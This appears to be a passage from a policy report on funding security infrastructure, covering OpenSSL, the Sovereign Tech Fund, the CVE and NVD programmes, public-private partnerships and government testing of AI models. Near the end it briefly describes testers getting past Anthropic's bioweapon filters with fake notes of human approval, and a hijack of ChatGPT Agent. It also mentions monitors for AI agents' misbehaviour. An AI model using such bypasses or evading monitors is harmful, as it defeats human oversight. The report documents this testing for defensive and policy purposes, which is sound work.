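More customers would not have solved the problem, because the project already had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody had time to work on. Nearly all its contracts paid for work a particular client wanted, not for reviewing old code or preparing releases. US Defense Department agencies had supported OpenSSL for a decade, but mainly to get it through a government certification, which Marquess thought did nothing for its overall quality.

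After Heartbleed, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 in a week, enough for 36 hours of work at the project's consulting rate. Companies gave much more through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund set up by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Its backers, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, had committed about $5.5 million over three years, eWeek (2015) reported. The fund paid two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years, and the project hired two more with donations and its own earnings. Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the four could do what the code needed instead of whatever brought in revenue.

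The code improved a great deal after Heartbleed. Walden found that monthly changes more than tripled and monthly contributors rose from about 7 to 21. The project reported 91 vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2016, about 30 a year, compared with four a year before Heartbleed. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the count rose mainly because people were finding old mistakes. The code also became simpler, the number of automated tests rose from 42 to 152, and most of the gains lasted until at least 2019.

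Money explains only part of OpenSSL's improvement after Heartbleed, because the bug also attracted volunteers and free tools. OpenSSL was famous by then, and a library that hasn't yet had a disaster would find it harder to attract either money or help.

OpenSSL (2023) called the fund a "short-term interim measure", and in 2020 its work became part of the new Open Source Security Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2021). Companies still sponsor OpenSSL, but the amounts vary too much from year to year to pay salaries. Since 2020 the project has relied mainly on support contracts for its income. In 2023 it had just over 70, which paid for eight full-time people, more than Marquess had asked for.

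Gifts surged after the crisis and then faded, but they kept the project going until it found customers. Industry has since provided other funding. Alpha-Omega's *Alpha Omega Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024) describes a grant for a security engineer at Node.js, a widely used system for running web software. The Node.js project had previously dealt with security problems only as they came up.

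Few projects could copy OpenSSL's recovery. OpenSSL's customers pay for help with old versions or with meeting a US government encryption standard. The maintainers of a popular AI test suite might sell similar help to developers and banks, but they would struggle to sell it for tests of rare disasters.

### Germany pays for upkeep

Germany has tried to pay for maintenance before something goes wrong. In September 2022 its economics ministry began financing the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays developers to maintain and improve widely used open-source software. The pilot round gave around €200,000 each to nine projects, including curl, a data-transfer tool found on billions of phones.

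The fund had €11.5 million to spend in 2023. For 2025, parliament's budget committee approved almost €29 million, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had less than $2 million a year from some of the world's richest companies. Demand for the German fund's money still far exceeded the supply. Heise online's *More than funding* reported that when the fund was about to become an agency, it had received 500 applications worth €114 million and had made €23.5 million available.

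The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) draws on interviews with six of the nine pilot projects. Most had used the money to speed up urgent work. One set up a worldwide rota so that somebody was always on call for failures. The projects could also work on the basic structure of their software, which commercial clients seldom pay for. None could charge its usual commercial rate, and some accepted 30% less.

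These are early accounts from people who received the money, and they don't show whether the software became safer. The Sovereign Tech Fund argued that uniform metrics can't measure success, partly because open-source projects don't track their users, but that seems too pessimistic. Walden measured OpenSSL's progress without user data, by counting changes, contributors and tests. With 500 applications, the fund could compare the projects it funded with similar ones it turned down.

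Maintenance is hard to fund because the maintainer often has nothing new to show at the end. In a 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers, one in three received no pay and another 30% earned too little from the work to live on, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship* (2025). The agency therefore created a fellowship that pays maintainers to review code, handle security reports and prepare releases rather than to produce set deliverables. It supported six maintainers in 2025. One of them, hugovk, credits the fellowship with making time for smooth releases of the programming language Python and for training others, in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*.

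Six fellows are very few, but the German budget is good evidence that a legislature will sometimes pay for upkeep. In January 2026, *Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund* (Reda, 2026) argued on behalf of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, for a European fund on the German model. Companies that use free software have an interest in taxpayers maintaining it. The German Sovereign Tech Fund's own evaluation recommended seeking more money from the private sector.

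### How a flaw gets its number

Each software flaw needs a name that everyone uses. Otherwise two security companies may describe the same flaw differently, and their customers can't tell whether they have already fixed it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) supplies these names. MITRE runs it for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the product's maker or to another organisation that can issue CVE numbers. CPO Magazine counted 460 of these organisations worldwide. One of them gives the flaw a number, such as CVE-2017-0144, and publishes a short record. Within about an hour, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies the record automatically. NVD analysts then add a severity score, the type of mistake and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST calls this step enrichment. Security programs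 download the results and compare them with the software a hospital or bank has installed.

About 300,000 users downloaded data from the National Vulnerability Database in the month before 7 April 2026, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The database received about $7.6 million in funding in 2023, or roughly $25 for each of those users. It is free to use, so it comes close to a textbook public good.

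### The contract that nearly lapsed

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire on 16 April and that it would then stop adding flaws to the catalogue. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE expected damage to national databases, security products, emergency response and critical infrastructure. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last moment, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

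CISA later said there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". MITRE gave a slightly different account, thanking CISA for having "identified incremental funding". In either case, a catalogue used worldwide had come within a day of stopping because of one US government contract.

CISA and MITRE have since agreed a longer-lasting contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now appears to have a protected place in it. The terms are secret, even from members of the programme's own board, so outsiders can't judge how long the money will last or what MITRE has promised in return.

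Other organisations also began to prepare for a failure. Board members and others created a CVE Foundation to seek funding beyond the US government, though it began to reconsider its plans once the contract was safe. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own system of identifiers, but the European database is built on CVE numbers, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out, so it is only a partial backup. The institute wants other governments to help pay for an international catalogue.

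There is a reasonable case for a single public funder. The CVE catalogue ran without interruption for the 26 years that the US government paid for it. CISA argues that private owners would face conflicts of interest, although the agency also has an interest in keeping the programme. It has said it is considering more varied sources of funding.

In late 2026 the CVE programme had secure funding, but its future form was undecided. A proposal in June would write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). That would make it harder for an administration to drop the catalogue quietly. By August officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September CISA published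 a plan for better records. Experts complained that the plan left out software identifiers and that CISA had not released the figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

### A backlog with several causes

Having two public funders did not protect the National Vulnerability Database. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half of the database's funding, but did not renew it for 2024. NIST's contract for analysts ran out in February 2024, and NIST almost stopped enriching vulnerability records.

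The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General blames management as well as money. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the old contractor. After CISA withdrew its money, the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more funding. NIST's leaders found extra funds only after the work had stopped for over a month. The new analysts were not fully trained until November.

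NIST promised to clear its backlog of software flaws by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST's analysts also missed the inspector general's standard of one working day for 34% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

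CISA had started its own enrichment service in May 2024, which gave users some protection. But CISA and NIST didn't coordinate and repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times. This cost NIST about $200,000, which is a small price for a backup. A bigger problem was that CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024 because it took too long, so the slowest part of the job again depended on NIST alone.

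The failures at the NVD suggest that the number of funders matters less than whether each has a firm obligation to pay. They also suggest that a shared service needs somebody with the authority and money to act when a funder leaves. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, depends on one government, much as CVE does. Adding a second government would reduce that risk only if it committed money for several years or had staff who could take over the work.

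### When AI finds the flaws

AI models have added to this load by making it much easier to search code for mistakes. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-September, and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year. In May the inspector general had projected only that the year's total would pass 60,000.

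AI doesn't explain all of the growth. Submissions had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and CVE had spent years recruiting more organisations to issue its numbers. Some of the new reports concern minor flaws. But each one takes someone's time, and the NVD's staff stayed at 21 people while submissions grew, according to The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026).

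NIST's analysts added details to the database entries for nearly 42,000 software flaws in 2025, a record. The same output in 2026 would cover less than half of the flaws forecast for that year. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

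NIST therefore stopped trying to enrich every entry in its vulnerability database. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised flaws that attackers are already using, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. It moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database.

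This is a sensible way to use 21 people, but it moves work and cost to the users. A large bank can analyse the remaining flaws itself or buy the analysis from a security company, but a small hospital will find that harder. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, a company that organises freelance security researchers, told The Record that no central body could sort this many reports. His company would gain from a less centralised system, but he is probably right about the volume.

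A public catalogue of AI incidents would need to plan for the same problem. Publishing a report costs little, but somebody has to check it, remove duplicates and decide how serious the incident is. If AI agents start filing reports too, a fixed yearly grant will soon be too small to cover this work.

### What AI developers have given

Several large AI developers helped pay for open-source security long before their models could find flaws in bulk. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all backed the fund set up after Heartbleed. Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs large amounts of malformed input until they fail. According to Walden, OSS-Fuzz found nine of the 16 OpenSSL flaws whose records named the method of discovery. Companies may support a shared tool more steadily than they give cash if they also need the tool for their own products.

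In 2026 developers gave on a larger scale. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it offered up to $100 million of free use of its models to organisations that would search important software for flaws. It also offered $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

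Credits like these are worth less than their face value. The developer counts them at its selling price, which may be well above the cost of running the model, and recipients learn to rely on a product they may later have to buy. The credits are still useful because the model can help defenders find and repair flaws before criminals use them.

Finding a flaw makes software safer only once a maintainer has accepted a repair and users have installed it. In one project that Alpha-Omega funded, researchers reported 79 security bugs, and maintainers had merged fixes for 25 of them by the time of the report. The rest may have needed more time, but many maintainers do this work unpaid in their evenings. An AI developer that gives away a flaw-finding model could do more good by also paying maintainers to deal with the flaws it finds.

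## What have public-private partnerships delivered in other fields?

AI developers can stop donating money and free use of their models at any time. A government that wants more dependable support can sign contracts with companies, as governments have done for decades in transport, health and manufacturing.

The results depend heavily on the kind of partnership. Under a long facilities contract, a company builds a road or hospital, often with borrowed money, and runs it for 20 or 30 years in return for tolls or government payments. In joint research, a government and several companies pool money and engineers and share what they learn. With an advance purchase commitment, a government or donor promises to buy a product that meets set requirements and pays only if somebody delivers it.

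### What a contract leaves out

No government can specify in a contract everything it wants from a contractor. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this matters more for some services than for others. In its theory of incomplete contracts, whoever controls a facility decides everything the contract doesn't mention.

Suppose a company runs safety tests for a government at a fixed price, and the contract doesn't mention one check. Skipping it saves the company $10,000 and raises the public's expected losses by $40,000. The company skips it, and society is $30,000 worse off. A government employee running the same tests would need permission to skip the check, and an official who knew about the $40,000 in expected losses would refuse it.

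If officials notice the gap after signing, they can pay the company to do the check. The company will want at least $10,000, and the government should be willing to pay up to $40,000. If they split the difference, the government pays $25,000 for a check it thought the contract already covered.

Hart and colleagues' formal model covers milder cases, in which the damage never exceeds the saving. A manager puts effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Each unit of effort costs 1, so society does best if the manager stops when the last unit's saving minus its damage equals 1, or c′ − b′ = 1. A private contractor keeps the saving and doesn't bear the damage, so it cuts too far, stopping only when c′ = 1. A public employee takes the damage into account, but the government can get part of the gain without the employee. Only the remaining fraction, λ (between 0 and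 1), is split equally between them, so the employee stops too early, when (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1.

Public employees have weak incentives to improve quality for the same reason. Suppose a better test would be worth $60,000 to the public and take $20,000 of effort to invent. A contractor would bargain with the government for half the test's value, or $30,000, and so would invent it. If λ is a half, an employee could bargain over only $30,000 of the value and would get $15,000, which is less than the effort required. The test produces a net gain of $40,000, more than the $30,000 lost through the skipped check, so the government does better with the contractor. If the test were worth only $45,000, the contractor would still invent it, but the net gain would be only $25,000, so the government would do better with its own staff.

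In the model, private provision is therefore cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are very valuable. They are more doubtful about prisons, because a contract can specify meals but not every situation in which a guard may use force.

The available evidence on prisons was thin. American private prisons cost perhaps 10% less, mainly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state still rated all three highly and thought differences in reporting might explain the gap.

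### Britain's private finance deals

Under Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI) and its successor, PF2, a company set up for each project borrowed the money to build a school, hospital or road. The government repaid the company over 25 to 30 years through a yearly charge that also covered maintenance and other services. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) counted more than 700 of these deals, with a capital value of about £60 billion. The government still owed £199 billion in charges running into the 2040s. Because the charges include decades of services, only part of the gap between the two figures is the cost of private finance.

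A group of PF2 schools provides a better comparison. They cost about 40% more than they would have with government borrowing. Interest explains much of the difference. Repaying £100 million over 30 years costs £34 million in interest at 2% and £73 million at 4%.

Governments got some benefits for the extra cost. Five of the eight departments that answered a question about building costs said PFI made those costs more certain, and PFI hospitals spent more on maintenance. But a government can also sign a fixed-price building contract or protect a maintenance budget without private finance. The Treasury never collected the data needed to show whether the benefits were worth the price, and the National Audit Office did not judge whether the programme was good value.

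Accounting rules made private finance attractive whether or not it was good value. Most of the debt didn't appear in the main measure of government borrowing, so a department with no capital budget could still have a hospital built. The Cato Institute's *Public-Private Partnerships* suggests that this was the main reason European governments used such deals.

The official test of value also favoured private finance. It discounted future payments at 6.09% a year, including inflation, so £100 due in 12 years counted as £49. The government was borrowing at 2.5% when it signed the schools deal, and at that rate the same payment would have counted as £74. When auditors took into account that the government could spread out repayments on its own debt, public finance became the better choice in most of the cases they examined. The Treasury rejected their criticisms.

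Long contracts are also hard to change. Liverpool's council was paying about £4 million a year for an empty school that had cost about £24 million to build, and it expected to pay £47 million over the final decade of the contract.

### How the risk came back to taxpayers

Private finance is supposed to transfer risk from the government to the company and its lenders. If a project costs too much, they should lose money, which gives them a reason to keep costs down. This works only if the government can let the company fail.

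In 2003, Metronet became responsible for two-thirds of the work of modernising the London Underground, under contracts worth at least £8.7 billion over their first seven and a half years. It collapsed in July 2007. The National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009) attributes the collapse mainly to the way the company was run. Its five shareholders were also its suppliers, so the firms that were meant to control costs earned money from the work. Metronet's managers couldn't get good cost information from them.

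The Department for Transport had expected Metronet's lenders to watch the company closely, but they had little reason to because the public sector had guaranteed 95% of its debt. When Metronet failed, the department provided £1.7 billion to buy that debt. Most of the money had paid for useful work, so the National Audit Office put the direct loss to taxpayers at between £170 million and £410 million. It also noted that Metronet had delivered £4.2 billion of maintenance and upgrades, and that its shareholders lost their investment.

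The department funded the work but hadn't signed the contracts, and it had few ways to intervene. By February 2006, Metronet was forecasting £1.2 billion of extra spending. It spent another £1.1 billion over the next year before agreeing to ask the contracts' arbiter who should pay. A parliamentary committee found that the department had ignored a clear 2004 warning against a "hands-off" approach, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010).

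Contractors can pass risk back to the government without collapsing, by asking for better terms once it depends on them. In *Granting and Renegotiating*, Guasch (2013) examined more than 1,000 concessions (contracts to run services such as water, roads and power) that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded to companies between 1985 and 2000. The parties renegotiated 30% of the concessions overall, but 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water and sanitation. Renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years into contracts meant to last 15 to 30 years.

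The operator alone asked for the renegotiation in 61% of cases and the government alone in 26%. Operators usually gained. About 62% of renegotiations raised prices for users, and 69% delayed investments the operator had promised. Governments broke promises too, for example by refusing agreed price rises before an election. Some changes were reasonable responses to currency crashes that nobody had planned for.

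When bidders expect to renegotiate, an auction can select a less efficient company. Suppose one company can run a service for $100 million, while a rival needs $110 million but expects to gain an extra $25 million by renegotiating. The rival can win by bidding $95 million. If it then gets the extra money, the government pays $120 million for a service it could have had for $100 million.

| Feature of the contract | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
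|---|---|---|---|
| Required particular investments | 70% | Set targets for performance | 18% |
| No regulator in place | 61% | Regulator in place | 17% |
| Went to the bidder with the lowest price for users | 60% | Went to the bidder offering the government most | 11% |
| Awarded by competitive bidding | 46% | Awarded by direct negotiation | 8% |

These are simple comparisons, and other differences between the contracts may explain part of each gap. In the last row, which leaves out telecommunications, companies that negotiated alone with a government probably renegotiated less because, as Guasch suggests, they got generous terms at the start. The row is therefore weak evidence against competition. Competition after the award mattered more. Operators renegotiated only about 10% of electricity contracts, partly because governments could usually turn to another supplier.

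European partnerships had similar trouble. The European Court of Auditors' *Public Private Partnerships in the EU* (2018) examined 12 projects in France, Greece, Ireland and Spain. Seven of the nine completed projects were between two months and more than four years late. Five motorways in Greece and Spain needed almost €1.5 billion in extra public money.

Greece accounted for €1.2 billion of that. Traffic fell far below forecasts during the financial crisis, lenders stopped paying and work halted. The government chose to pay more rather than abandon half-built roads and face lawsuits. The cost per kilometre of the three Greek motorways rose by 36%, and two of them were shortened by roughly half. A crisis that severe would have hurt road projects however they were funded, and the auditors had found delays in ordinary public projects too. But the Greek government had also signed the contracts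 before it had the land and environmental permits, which would have been a mistake even without the crisis.

Most of the completed projects were well maintained, as in Britain. Contracts that cut payments when upkeep is poor seem to work as intended.

Of the 12 projects, the French broadband ones are the closest to AI. Three of the four had contracts of 18 to 24 years and relied partly on wireless equipment that needed costly updates every five or six years. When France adopted a plan for much faster internet, it faced paying for new networks in places where the contracts for the old ones had more than a decade left.

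### Paying for a vaccine that works

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries in the 2000s. Drug companies had a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the others were in late trials. But once a company had built an expensive factory to supply poor countries, buyers could insist on a price that barely covered the cost of making each dose. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it discourages companies from building enough capacity.

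In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help supply developing countries with pneumococcal vaccines. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a share of that amount earned the same share of the fund as a bonus on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, or 15% of the need, so each was entitled to $225 million.

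Tying the bonus to capacity was important. If the donors had paid it on every dose regardless of capacity, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

By 2016, manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course by 2018, and researchers estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives. Some of those lives might have been saved without the purchase commitment, because companies might have supplied the vaccine anyway, only later or at a higher price. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, say nobody has a valid comparison to settle this.

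The rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a cause of severe diarrhoea, offers a partial comparison. The same countries were introducing it with donor support but no advance commitment. Coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global average almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This compares only two vaccines, whose uptake may have differed for other reasons, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews, called for more checks on the estimates.

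The scheme had little effect on research, since the first vaccines were nearly finished when it began. Donors may also have overpaid. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less than $3.50 at the start. But a low offer is risky when the product is worth far more than it costs. On one set of assumptions, offering $2 would have been a mistake if it created even a 4% chance of the companies refusing.

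Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, began in May 2020. It combined promises to buy vaccines with direct funding for research, trials and factories. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine, which they did in December.

*Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* concludes that the programme's promises to buy vaccines probably sped up both research and delivery in the United States. Their separate effect is hard to measure because scientists had already been working on the underlying technology for years, often with public money, and rich countries would have bought a successful vaccine anyway. The promises' largest effect was probably to get companies to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

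### Chip makers who shared their tools

In 1987, 14 American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, because they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half of the budget. The members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing secrets, so SEMATECH moved towards improving the equipment they all bought and agreeing on common standards for it. American chip makers regained their lead in the early 1990s, and the consortium gave up federal funding after 1996.

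SEMATECH's part in this recovery is uncertain because a trade agreement with Japan, the success of American microprocessors and Korean competition in memory chips also contributed. Some of the public money may have paid for research that the members would have done anyway. The strongest evidence of SEMATECH's value to its members is that they kept funding it after the subsidy ended.

SEMATECH's change of direction suggests that AI developers might agree to share software for running tests or a common format for reporting incidents. They have more to lose by pooling what they know about training models, and are unlikely to do so, because they compete on how capable their models are.

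### When partnerships work, and whether AI fits

In the partnerships that worked better, the government could measure what it was buying, had a rival supplier available, employed people who understood the work, and could refuse to pay without causing a disaster. The vaccine commitment met these conditions fairly well, while Metronet met almost none of them.

| Condition | AI evaluation | AI security |
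|---|---|---|
| Measurable output | Yes for repeating a set test; no for finding unknown dangers | Yes for a working attack or a repaired flaw; no for proving a system safe |
| Competition | Weak, with few evaluators and access controlled by developers | Strong for ordinary security testing; weak for protecting a developer's own models |
| Skilled public buyer | Yes in Britain; too few staff in the United States | Some skill in security agencies, but CISA has lost many staff |
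| Credible exit | Good if contracts are short and the government owns the tests | Good for testing; poor if an agency relies on one developer's model |

Measurement is the hardest condition for AI evaluation to meet. A government can pay an evaluator to run a predefined hacking test on a model and can repeat some of the runs to check the result. It can't easily specify how hard the evaluator should look for an ability nobody has seen before. An evaluator on a fixed fee saves money by giving up early, and its report will look much like that of an evaluator who tried everything. Giving up early is equivalent to the skipped check in Hart and colleagues' theory, and the risk of it is a good reason for governments to do some of the most open-ended testing themselves.

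The same theory supports a substantial role for private evaluators, because testing methods become outdated quickly and good new ones are valuable. A government could pay outsiders to invent tests and run established ones, while its own staff search for unfamiliar dangers and judge the results. UK AISI has enough specialists to work this way. The US testing centre has a much smaller budget and would struggle to supervise many contracts, much as the Department for Transport struggled to follow Metronet's costs.

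A buyer can measure more in AI security. Tests can show whether an attack works, and a program's maintainers can confirm that a repair fixes the flaw. Security companies and freelance researchers already compete for this work. But a count of flaws can mislead, since a contractor paid for each one will look for the easiest to find. Only the developer controls the computers that hold its model weights, so the government has no rival supplier for protecting them from theft. Its bargaining power depends on its agreement with the developer.

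Governments should find it easier to leave partnerships with AI evaluators than those for railways and roads, because evaluators don't own infrastructure that millions of people use every day. A government can replace an evaluator within months if it has kept the test questions, software and results. It loses that advantage if it licenses everything to a single company or signs a ten-year contract. Contracts of one or two years, with part of the work going to a second evaluator, would suit this field because tests go out of date so quickly. But these contracts would cost more to administer, and evaluators would need some assurance of future work before they hired people or built secure rooms.

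An advance purchase commitment could provide that assurance for some tools. A government might promise $50 million for a monitor that raises few false alarms and catches at least 95% of the misbehaviour that government testers plant in AI agents' records. Companies would pay for their own failed attempts. The testers would need to keep their examples secret and change them often, or companies would build monitors that recognise those examples and little else.

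The best design for an advance market commitment depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready, according to *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022). For a product that is far from ready, the 2020 paper recommends making users pay part of the price, so that donors don't waste money on something that meets the specification but nobody wants. Government agencies that wanted the monitor could pay a share from their own budgets. An advance market commitment wouldn't work for a method of preventing rare catastrophes until someone found a way to show, before payment, that the method worked.

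## How far can partnerships between governments and AI developers go?

A government that hires an evaluator can specify the work and refuse to pay if it is poor. It has less control over AI developers, which let officials test their models for free and can stop whenever they like. These partnerships have found faults in important products, but they depend on goodwill between a few companies and a few officials, which briefly ran out in June 2026.

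### Agreements to test

Britain's arrangements grew out of promises that leading developers made at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government has since signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and others that include work with UK AISI. The memoranda are not legally binding.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Developers often supply models with safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

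Under the original agreements, each company promised NIST access to its major new models. But the agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

### The June order and its secret tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury and the security agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models".

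Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They also help officials choose the partners, who get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. The order deals only with hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground alone. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

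The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not asked for 2027 funding for one of its new responsibilities, a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The NSA writes the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the government would catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because banks and utilities currently cannot tell whether they qualify.

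The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to leaked details reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's employees would have limited access. The limit on employee access could be the most valuable part of the framework, because much of OpenAI's trouble in 2026 involved models that only its staff were using, but it would apply only during the review.

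### An accord without a penalty

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

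Banks and other listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, but the law requires their outside audit and punishes companies that mislead the auditor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." ABC News reported that in November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

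The accord may still change behaviour. A director on the oversight committee who receives a bad report will find it hard to claim ignorance later, in court or to shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies' December promise to hire auditors by the end of that month is the first part of the accord that outsiders can check.

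### What the testing has achieved

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In late 2024, CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public has seen only a small share of the work since then.

The best-documented repairs date from 2025, when CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the agent before its launch but found these flaws only afterwards, so customers were exposed in the meantime.

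Government testers also got past an early version of the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. In one case they added false notes that a human had already approved the conversation. In another they disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

These are strong results for small teams. But most of the details come from the companies, which choose what to disclose and benefit from looking cooperative. It is also unclear from the number of evaluations how many changed a developer's plans. The best-known cancelled launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed OpenAI's own tests.

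### Shared research money

UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, began in July 2025 with about £15 million. The British and Canadian governments, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities contributed. OpenAI added £5.6 million in early 2026. A public body that organises a fund like this can make each company less tempted to let the others pay, because it asks them all to contribute at once. The companies' contributions are still tiny compared with their budgets.

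The United States could raise private money through the proposed NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept gifts from companies and charities. The EPIC Act, which would create the foundation, has been introduced in Congress twice but has not passed. IFP expects the foundation to pay for fellowships and large joint projects, which are hard for a government agency to run under ordinary spending rules. CAISSI would still need appropriations for its core work.

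The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, already has such a foundation, through which alcohol companies pledged most of the money for a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. NIH stopped the trial in June 2018 after finding that its staff had privately sought the companies' support and that the design favoured a good result for alcohol. The foundation was meant to separate the donors from the scientists, but it could not keep the trial independent once officials had discussed the study with the donors.

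A NIST Foundation could reduce this risk by accepting developers' money only for general purposes, such as fellowships and shared equipment, and by disclosing every gift. It should not let a developer pay for tests of its own model. Fellowships still carry some risk, since a fellow may later examine the company that funded the fellowship.

### A model the government took offline

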